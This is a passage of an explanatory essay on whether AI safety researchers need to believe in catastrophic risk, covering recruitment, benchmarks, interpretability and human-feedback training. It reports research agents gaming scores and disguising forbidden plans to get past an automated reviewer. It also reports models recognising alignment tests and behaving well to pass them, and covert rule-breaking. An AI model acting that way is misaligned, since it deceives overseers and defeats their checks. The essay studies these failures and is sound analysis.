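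In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, adapted the method to train models not to break rules covertly, a problem that bears on catastrophic risk much more directly than the watermark does. Covert rule-breaking fell sharply in their tests but didn't disappear. The models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. Barak, who had doubted takeover scenarios in print, co-authored this study too, and so worked on one of the behaviours that make takeover seem possible.

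### How often does it work?

Aaronson and Barak are hand-picked successes, so their cases cannot show how often the strategy works. They are well known because they are eminent and write blogs. No one would hear about a theorist who read the list of open problems, thought about one for an afternoon and went back to her own research. Both men are also theoretical computer scientists, whose discipline is close to machine learning, so their cases are weak evidence of how a psychologist or biologist would fare. OpenAI also offered them a lot besides an interesting problem, including colleagues who were building some of the world's most advanced systems.

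UK AISI is well placed to find out how many people its grants brought into alignment research. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. The other 41 teams were interested enough to write a full application and good enough to be considered seriously. In two or three years, UK AISI could compare what the two groups have published and check how many members of each had worked on alignment before. The comparison wouldn't be perfectly fair, because the unfunded proposals were presumably somewhat weaker. But if most of the 41 teams did alignment research anyway, the grants probably recruited fewer people than the number of awards suggests.

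## Does a researcher need to believe in the risk to do work that reduces it?

Aaronson and Barak did safety research despite doubting the gloomier forecasts, but disbelief might still affect which problems a scientist chooses. Belief in the risk here means thinking a catastrophe is likely enough to be worth working against. A scientist can lack that belief and still understand well how a catastrophe might happen, as a historian can understand a religion she doesn't believe in.

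### Choices nobody supervises

The argument that belief matters starts from the fact that researchers do much of their work unsupervised. Suppose a statistician has a three-year grant to make language models indicate when their answers are uncertain. She decides which models to test, what counts as success, and when the work is ready to publish. Her funder sees only a proposal at the start and some papers at the end.

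A researcher might notice that one model is less candid about its own abilities than about anything else. This could be a quirk of the training data. Finding out would take months, no benchmark covers it, and reviewers may not care. If she isn't thinking about catastrophic risk, she will probably decide whether to investigate as scientists usually do, based on what she can publish, what she can measure and what makes her curious. If she worried that a model might hide its abilities from its developers, she would want to put aside all her other work to find out.

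Small differences in such choices can add up. If a project involves 20 choices, and each has a 98% chance of keeping the work relevant to catastrophic risk, the chance that all 20 do is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At 90% per choice, it falls to 12%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected, which is too pessimistic. If someone who keeps the risk in mind reviews the project after every five choices and corrects any mistakes, then even at 90% per choice, the work has a 59% chance of still being relevant at each review. The argument is therefore strongest for scientists who work alone for years, since good supervision can do much to make up for a researcher's lack of belief in the risk.

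It also assumes that scientists who aren't thinking about the risk will tend to choose other problems. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, gives this some support. Its author was surprised that few AI researchers took up alignment out of intellectual curiosity, even though it offered the kind of novel, foundational problems that scientists typically love. They became interested once alignment methods proved useful for language models. Much of the research then became more "pragmatic", and many of the conceptual problems stayed unsolved. This is one person's recollection, but it is some evidence against the hope that curiosity alone will lead scientists to the hardest questions.

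### Looking where the light is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a harsher version of the argument in 2022. In MIRI's revised edition of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that the lethal problems of very capable AI don't show up in the same way when people try to get today's systems to work, so the incentive to fix a product doesn't force anyone to solve them. This challenges the concrete-problems pitch, which relies on present systems having a version of the problem that matters.

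One of Yudkowsky's examples is a detector that checks a model's internal workings for bad intentions. Training a model against the detector partly improves the model's intentions and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. A scientist could publish and sell a more accurate detector without addressing that problem. Yudkowsky thinks almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can "appear to succeed" and publish. He asks why they would take on a harder problem, at which they will probably fail, if they can get funding for the work they do now. He also thinks the field cannot recognise real progress, so a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise.

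John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described how this might happen in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth calls research on easy problems "streetlighting" and explains it with invented newcomers to the field.

Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some toy results. He feels he is making progress, and his funders can see progress on something, so he continues. Nobody can easily measure whether his results help humanity survive. If this happens across a field, most of the people left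 in it will be working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

Carol, another newcomer, also starts on latent knowledge. She realises that if an AI can tamper with the sensors used to check on it, people may never find out that anything is wrong, so they can't learn from failures or train them away. She wonders for a few seconds whether a solution could do without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks any excuses come afterwards, when she may add an assumption that removes the difficulty or call the easier version a useful step. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

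This is a plausible account of how central problems go unsolved, but it is a poor argument for requiring belief. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which draw in people who already take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky, too, is describing the existing AI safety field, which many people joined because they were worried. If they are right about the field, believing in the risk has not kept its members working on the hard problems. A funder who pays for visible results will keep paying Bob whether or not he believes in the risk of extinction.

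Belief may even push some people towards quicker and easier work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to be "standing around writing". By contrast, a mathematician with no deadline in mind can spend a decade on one question.

But when a project fails, belief can affect what a researcher does next. Alice moved from latent knowledge research to governance, another way of reducing the same risk. A complexity theorist who had joined only because the problem was interesting would more likely have returned to complexity theory.

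Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. In his experience, physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to "immediately see footholds" where others see none. He would also like them to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that they encourage each other to work on the hard parts. He asks that recruits have ability and understand the problem. A physicist could see why sensor tampering defeats every ordinary check and still doubt that anyone will build an AI that does it, just as a cryptographer can design against an attacker more capable than any she knows of. But reaching that understanding takes time, and people who think the danger is silly may not bother.

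Wentworth supports his account with stories and links to other essays, and he says he takes the prevalence of streetlighting mostly as given. Two later reviewers on the forum disagreed about the essay's value. One thought much of what he criticises is sensible prioritising of problems people can make progress on, and that most work in any field is poor anyway. The other found the essay insightful, but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste without directly trying to solve the whole problem. If the second reviewer is right, a scientist with good research taste doesn't need to consider the risk in every decision.

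### Judging the work instead of the worker

A funder who can tell good alignment work from bad has little reason to ask about motives. In a forum discussion of academic groups, one commenter observed that some research not motivated by existential risk was more relevant to it than some research that was, and wanted people to evaluate work by its technical content. Another reader had tried this with academic papers for about two hours. He could summarise the work quite quickly but found it hard to figure out the motivations. A sceptic's paper may well contain something useful that she has no reason to point out, so somebody else has to notice it.

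People also regularly contribute to goals they don't share. An electrician can wire a hospital properly without caring about medicine. In an older forum exchange, a contributor to alignment theory admitted that he had started mainly to get attention there. He recommended offering outsiders ordinary incentives such as feedback, citations and money. Someone replied that prestige attracts people who then have a reason to redefine the field, perhaps as "solving problems with self-driving cars", so that their own work counts. The contributor answered that alignment research was unusually easy to evaluate in detail, easier than a builder's work on a house.

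Much of the disagreement over whether researchers need to believe in the risk is about whether other people can check their work. A competent reader can check a proof line by line, whatever its author believes. But alignment also requires judgments, such as whether the assumptions of a theorem about debate describe a real model, and even a very careful reader could miss an error in them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. It warns that AI systems doing this research could produce compelling results with systematic errors that neither people nor other systems notice, leaving developers confident that a dangerous system is safe. The paper is about research by AI, but people can make this kind of mistake too.

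When nobody can judge the work, believing in the risk doesn't provide a way to judge it. A researcher who fears catastrophe can make the same false assumption as one who doesn't. Belief might give a researcher a stronger reason to search for flaws in her own work, which is what Yudkowsky wants key people to do. But it might also make her reluctant to find them if she has staked her hopes on the idea.

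One reason to include doubters is that shared assumptions could easily go unexamined in AI safety. Transformer describes the field as a parallel world in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". A reader discussing *Automated alignment is harder than you think* online gave an example of what outsiders can add, from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had verified that autopilots met their specifications, but aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as designed. Human-factors researchers from outside engineering introduced ideas such as mode confusion, in which a pilot loses track of what the automation is doing.

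The example supports recruiting from other disciplines more than it supports recruiting sceptics. The human-factors researchers presumably believed that plane crashes were a real danger. A psychologist who is terrified of AI might notice the same gap in a safety argument as one who isn't. Sceptics have an advantage only when the mistake is in the case for the danger, for instance if everyone is preparing for a kind of deception that real models don't show.

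*Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of posts by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, combines parts of both positions. They admired how well machine learning researchers solve problems when given a clear goal and a way to measure progress, and wanted to give them interesting safety tasks they could start right away. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did this for academics, and Hendrycks and Woodside later explained that much of its audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Readers could work on the problems without believing in the risk because people who took it seriously had already chosen the problems.

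Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research less directly connected to its original purpose could drift away from it, especially when done by people less motivated by that purpose. They thought researchers and grantmakers who cared about existential risk would therefore have to keep the field relevant. They also hoped that more researchers would eventually accept the arguments about risk. How far the work of researchers recruited this way has actually drifted is a separate, empirical question.

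A critic of the series objected to its message that machine learning researchers could make significant progress on safety "without really changing what they're doing". He doubted that finding good metrics would be enough, and argued that theory could identify dangers the metrics missed. Woodside replied that theory had produced little of use in deep learning, so he expected iterative engineering to work better, though it leaves more room for error. Both cared about safety but disagreed about which research to do.

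### Which tasks need belief least?

How much belief could help depends on how much of the problem somebody else has already specified.

| Task | Who can tell whether it went well | What belief might add |
|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute a stated conjecture | Anyone able to check the proof | Almost nothing |
| Raise the score on a fixed set of safety tests | A computer program, if the tests are good | Some reluctance to exploit weak tests |
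| Build the tests | Other specialists, partly | A reason to look for failures no customer has complained about |
| Set a field's agenda | Probably nobody for years | A purpose to choose by |

UK AISI's invitation to complexity theorists illustrates the conjecture. If a theorist proves that the estimator in a debate needs exponential time, her proof is equally useful whether she wanted to reduce catastrophic risk or to get tenure. But whoever set the agenda had to decide that debate was worth repairing, and they couldn't have decided that from complexity theory alone.

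Believing in the risk isn't enough to set a research agenda. Critch and Christiano both took catastrophic risk seriously but disagreed about whether robustness research would reduce it. Setting an agenda also takes technical judgment and some idea of what companies will do without being asked. Still, a person who thinks catastrophe is a fantasy would have trouble ranking problems by how much solving them would help prevent one, unless they relied on someone else's account of how it might happen.

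A few people who are thinking about the risk could, in principle, specify enough problems for hundreds of researchers who aren't. It is harder to help a statistician with her own three-year grant this way, because she makes her most important choices after the problems have been specified.

### When AI agents do the specified work

AI agents can now do some of the alignment work that least requires belief in catastrophic risk. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth). For each failure, they chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model (about two to seven billion parameters) for the agents to improve.

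Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. They could see each other's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on benchmark data. A method was disqualified if it significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

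If a model scored $b_i$ on benchmark $i$ before training and $s_i$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that the method closed is

$$c_i = \frac{s_i - b_i}{1 - b_i}$$

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and nothing on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 47%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to do well by exploiting the weaknesses of a single test.

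In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

They also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The participants produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

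The comparison is quite unfair to the people, and Chen and colleagues write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". Only the agents could see their scores and try again. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, against about four human ideas per failure, so they had far more chances to get a lucky score. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed 20% on average. It puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

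A second experiment provides better evidence about the value of human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so once people had specified the problem this fully, an experienced researcher's choice of where to start made no clear difference. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read human research first.

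Agents working towards a score also sometimes cheated. A monitor found that they had broken the rules, or tried to, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a higher score. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. A human researcher who cared only about the score would face similar temptations, and similar checks would help guard against them.

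People still made the scores meaningful by choosing the failures, validating the benchmarks and keeping one hidden. When the agents worked towards only a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Fallible humans had also decided what the benchmark would measure, although the study's original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version refers more cautiously to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

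In an earlier study of automated research, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three cases at Arcadia Impact, found that the metrics given to agents often did not capture the intent of the alignment task. Chen and colleagues list a related problem, which is that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

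These results may mean, though none of the studies tested it, that human effort will become more valuable in choosing problems and less valuable in solving well-specified ones. That would weaken the concrete-problems pitch. Specifying a problem completely lets a scientist contribute without a view on catastrophe, but it also makes the problem easier to hand to an AI agent. The remaining human work would be choosing problems, where belief is supposed to matter most.

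The shift may be slower than the study suggests. Many of its experiments took half an hour on small models, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That result is impressive, but it was measured by the same automated audit the agent had been trying to improve on.

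Choosing problems also takes knowledge that people worried about AI may not have. Psychologists have long designed tests that people try to fake, and statisticians know how a sample can miss rare events. So recruiters may still want scientists who doubt the risk, but for work that is less well defined than solving a list of open problems. For example, they could show a statistician a safety score and ask her what it misses. She could answer without fearing a catastrophe, but she would need to understand what worries the people who do.

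## Has research recruited this way moved away from catastrophic risk?

Measuring drift requires comparing the problems recruits work on with the problems that they, or researchers like them, would have worked on otherwise. Suppose a statistician used to improve ad targeting and now trains medical classifiers to flag uncertain predictions. Her new work may do little to prevent a catastrophe, but recruiting her hasn't taken anyone away from that problem, because she wasn't working on it before. Recruiting her would have diverted effort from catastrophic risk if she had been about to study models that hide their abilities, or if her grant would otherwise have paid for such a study.

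The share of a field's researchers who work on catastrophic risk can fall without any loss of work on that risk. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 80 work on problems that bear on catastrophe. The field then recruits another 900, and 90 of them choose such problems. The share falls from 80% to 17%, but the number of people doing relevant work rises from 80 to 170. Recruitment does harm if the newcomers draw some of the original 80 away from these problems, for example because reviewers and funders start to expect the kind of work that most people now do.

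Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for scientists recruited through the concrete-problems pitch. The existing evidence covers AI safety research in general, and many of those researchers probably never heard any pitch.

### What 383 safety papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large academic databases, finishing on 1 November 2023, and found 2,666 papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

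They sorted what remained into eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | What the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that fail on mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can see, and violations of privacy or ethics |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices, models that are slow to retrain |
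| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals don't match what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break rules while they learn |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a model, and poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction, modify themselves or bypass their reward signal |

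Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh consider this breadth healthy. They compare the work on noise with reliability engineering in aviation and nuclear power, and want people to see AI safety as a continuation of older kinds of safety engineering. They think tying the field to existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public the idea that the field studies nothing else, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures. They add that existential risk still deserves research and debate.

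The review is good evidence that many people do safety research for reasons other than concern about extinction. It is much weaker evidence that talk of extinction keeps people out, because it counts only published papers, which come from researchers who weren't kept out. Testing that claim would require finding researchers who considered safety work but stayed away, and asking them why.

In the same table, the problems closest to losing control of an AI system come last, while the largest group of papers is about messy data. A critic could read this as evidence of drift, but it is partly a result of the choice of search terms. In statistics, "robust" is the ordinary word for a method that copes with noise and outliers, so searching for it finds many papers on those topics. One of the main clusters of terms in the review covers techniques such as support vector machines and random forests,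 which hardly anyone expects to cause a catastrophe.

The review also leaves out most preprints and all forum posts, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. People worried about catastrophe publish much of their work there. A paper on an agent that resists shutdown is therefore less likely to be in the sample than a paper on mislabelled images.

The eight types also don't separate work relevant to catastrophic risk from other work. Research on agents whose goals differ from people's counts as "lack of control enforcement", in the middle of the table, and much interpretability research counts as "lack of monitoring", near the top. Because the review doesn't compare recruits with anyone else, it can't show whether how people were recruited changed what they chose to study.

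### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Knowing a paper's topic doesn't settle whether the work makes AI systems safer or just better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated this for benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers report progress. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capabilities as gains in safety. (Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, is one of the authors.)

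They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix $B$, with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weights $w$ that spread the models out as much as possible when each model gets the single score

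$$\text{capability}_i = (Bw)_i$$

This number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

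| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering hard questions used in scalable oversight research | 78% and 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% and 79% |
| Withstanding older attacks that alter text | 46% to 82% |
| Avoiding social bias | −37% to 33% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | −43% to −28% |
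| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% to −81% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. More capable models do better on these without any work aimed at safety, so a company could train a larger model and announce progress on safety. A scientist who spends three years improving results on such a benchmark may find that the next generation of models would have reached the same scores without her work.

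A high correlation doesn't show that the property is unimportant, or that every method of improving it is capabilities research. The Brier score, for example, measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. It improves when the model is right more often and when its stated probabilities better match how often it is right. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration alone, so a better Brier score may just reflect a bigger model. But if a statistician tries two calibration methods on the same model, accuracy barely changes, and the Brier score is a fair way to compare them.

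The verdict on scalable oversight is open to a similar objection. Both benchmarks are sets of difficult questions, so better models answer more of them. A researcher testing an oversight method would keep the models fixed and check whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer more often with the method than without it. The 78% and 89% figures are not evidence about how that experiment would turn out, but they do show that a higher score on the questions is not, by itself, progress on oversight.

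Low correlations also need careful interpretation. A meaningless benchmark, such as one that scores models by the number of letters in their names, could have a low correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark is good. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in twenty. The correlation for weapons knowledge is negative almost by definition, because models that know more in general usually know more about weapons too.

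*Safetywashing* describes one fairly clear case of drift. Early research on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, used measures that corrected for a model's general ability. Later work replaced these with tests more closely tied to capability, although the original researchers had wanted to keep their measurements separate from it. Ren and colleagues conclude that once a benchmark becomes popular, asking people to use it properly seldom works, so benchmark designers should build the correction into the test.

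The study doesn't show that researchers who doubt catastrophic risk cause the problem. Ren and colleagues cite preference alignment as research that started from high-level risks and worked down to an experiment. They say scalable oversight was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted little interest elsewhere. Benchmarks in both areas were highly correlated with general capabilities. So were benchmarks for robustness to naturally difficult images, an area that started from flaws in existing systems. Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to applicants who describe capabilities research as safety to please funders, which resembles the relabelling Hobbhahn reported. But they also blame a habit of counting anything by a famous safety researcher as safety work.

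More recent results suggest that some of the properties people want don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Chen and colleagues' rule against alignment methods that damage a model's general abilities is close to the control that *Safetywashing* calls for, although it doesn't guarantee that the benchmark measures the right thing.

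### Adversarial robustness

The research on jailbreaks grew out of a problem with no obvious connection to catastrophe. Researchers discovered that they could take a picture a model classified correctly, change the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference, and get the model to give it a different label. This became a game with precise rules. In a common version, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, and looks for the altered image $x'$ on which the model does worst:

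$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \,\le\, 8/255} L(f(x'),\,y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the model and $L$ measures the model's error. The defender tries to train a model whose error stays low even in this worst case. Academics liked this game, probably because anyone could take part and see how well others had done.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cited about 70 papers that treated resistance to limited changes to an input as a form of security. They argued that most papers on defences studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter. His viewers want him to succeed, so they don't mind a strange crop or a wide border. Because he doesn't need invisible changes,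 a defence against them won't stop him.

That looks like a field drifting away from its stated purpose, though that purpose was security, not preventing a catastrophe. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also valued the problem as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. Later figures from Ren and colleagues support this view, since resistance to small pixel changes had a correlation of −42% with accuracy on images. Work on these changes therefore seems distinct from work on capability, even though the changes don't resemble a real attack.

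The game also arguably bears on catastrophic risk. If developers train an agent to satisfy a neural network that scores its actions, the agent is in effect searching for inputs that fool the scorer. A scorer that is easy to fool makes reward hacking more likely. Ren and colleagues list this argument among "dubious" ones because they want measurements instead.

Language models changed what the field studies. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe researchers moving from attacks that alter an image's pixels to jailbreaks, hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, and open models that people could retrain for harmful purposes. The change is especially clear in machine unlearning, which began as the removal of one data point's influence from a model. Researchers can do that exactly in some settings. They now also want to remove everything a model knows about bioweapons while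 leaving its knowledge of biology intact.

These problems bear on catastrophic risk much more directly than altered pictures did, though researchers may have moved to them only because language models became widely used. A student recruited in 2016 with a puzzle about misclassified pictures could have been working a few years later on how to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon. This is about the best example of a concrete problem leading to important work, although nobody could have promised that outcome.

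Research that has moved closer to catastrophic risk hasn't necessarily reduced it. Rando and colleagues write that the older problem of small pixel changes fooling image classifiers remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they consider the newer problems with language models harder to define, solve and evaluate. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model as the judge, and attackers may be able to fool it too. Attackers can write anything, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Even if a defense survives every attack its designer can think of, she has little idea how close those attacks came to the worst case.

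Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the problems are harder because researchers are finally working on the real ones. They agree that demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. But for scientific understanding they recommend smaller, well-defined problems, since researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving the broad ones. A scientist who follows this advice might well return to something like the pixel game. Whether she has moved away from catastrophic risk depends on later uses of her work, which neither she nor her funder can know when she starts.

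Money also affects which problems academics choose. To test properly for a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in the training data), a researcher should train models with and without it, but training a leading model once can cost millions of dollars. Less than a decade ago, Transformer notes, a handful of graphics processors was enough to train a language model. A university researcher who is deeply worried about catastrophe may still have to work on smaller, less relevant systems because they are all she can afford.

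### Interpretability

Interpretability has attracted many newcomers. Much of the excitement has been about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a list of 20 ways the research might help, such as by improving predictions about future systems and detecting deceptive models.

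Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, disagreed with most of the list. He taught interpretability in his own safety courses and found it an excellent introduction to the field. He suggested that its best use might be as a "honeypot" for technical people who should then go and do something else, but they stayed in interpretability. Of 16 final projects at the ARENA training programme in June 2023, 14 were on interpretability, and hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as other safety hackathons. He admitted that he had once chosen interpretability himself largely because he could reuse his background in mathematics.

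Most of these students had signed up for AI safety courses, so many had presumably heard the case for catastrophic risk. If they were drifting, an enjoyable problem that suited their skills drew them away. A scientist recruited through the concrete-problems pitch would feel the same attraction, perhaps more strongly, because the pitch appeals to her curiosity.

Charbel-Raphaël doubted that the research would catch a deceptive model. A part of a network that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects, and inspecting that part alone can't show which. He thought researchers were more likely to discover deception by prompting the model. He also worried that understanding models' internals would help people build faster and more capable models. In a comment, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with this way of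 judging new science, arguing that big breakthroughs open possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand.

Two years later, Google DeepMind's team partly changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems it considered necessary for advanced AI to go well. The team would now check its progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models chosen to stand in for the real goal.

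One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped people would find the features easy to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools, and some designs got better at reconstructing the original activity from a given number of features. But nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error was. The team then tried practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept some interest in them because they did help people discover unexpected things inside models.

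Nanda offers an example from Anthropic of what he wants instead. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Without that work, a more capable model would have looked like a safer one, which is the mistake *Safetywashing* warns about. The technique was also fairly simple, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

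The team at Google DeepMind was always working toward the safety of very advanced AI, but it still spent many months improving a metric that turned out to mean little. Its concern for safety may have helped it notice this, since it kept asking what the metric was for. But a scientist with no view on catastrophe could have asked whether the features made a better classifier, and would have got the same disappointing answer.

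The new approach has critics on both sides. One commenter argued that planning research around its likely impact discourages the open-ended curiosity that drove people like Newton and Darwin. Another, who had deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, thought the disappointment was foreseeable and the field had been too enthusiastic. Nanda accepts that some people should pursue basic science, but he expects curiosity-driven projects to be over-represented anyway because researchers enjoy them. He advises setting a time limit for such projects, often a couple of weeks, and then checking whether they are leading anywhere.

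That disagreement continues. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability now has to beat simpler methods that never look inside a model, so projects survive by scoring well even if they produce no understanding. On the other hand, Angell and colleagues' 2026 method for estimating rare harms uses models' internals in the practical way Nanda recommends. It achieves much less than reading a model's intentions would, but anyone can check its estimates against a brute-force count.

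### Human-feedback training

Training AI systems on human feedback began as research on oversight and ended up making products much better. In 2016 Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors had described the difficulty of consulting people about everything a system does. The next year the two of them and several colleagues published a method that needs far fewer judgments. A person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second network learns to give each example a score $r$, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring $A$ to $B$ is

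$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, the network predicts that 73% of people would choose $A$. The system can then train on any number of new attempts, with the network rather than people scoring them. Companies later used this kind of training to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions.

Researchers classify the same work in opposite ways. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include using human feedback to make language models follow instructions among their influential examples of research on keeping AI under control. Ren and colleagues conclude from measured correlations that preference benchmarks mostly track capability, and note that people prefer intelligent assistants.

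A model that tries to do what its user asked is better aligned than one that doesn't, and it is also easier to sell. But training a model to produce what people approve of leaves much of the original oversight problem unsolved. If people can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, they will reward the wrong one too.

It is hard to say whether training on human feedback has reduced catastrophic risk on balance. The method gave developers a practical way to influence how a model behaves, but it also helped make AI popular enough to attract enormous investment. Human feedback is a poor example of sceptics moving a field away from catastrophic risk, because Christiano and Amodei had been thinking about advanced AI and its dangers for years before they published the method.

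### What academics contribute without the risk motive

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that people who worry about catastrophe overlook a great deal of useful work by people who don't. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the part relevant to controlling very advanced AI, he used

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

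where $C$ is the share of AI research on capabilities, $S$ is the share on short-term safety, $CS$ is the part of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety, and $SL$ is the part of short-term safety that carries over to the long term. He then assumed that a unit of this work is 80% less useful than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

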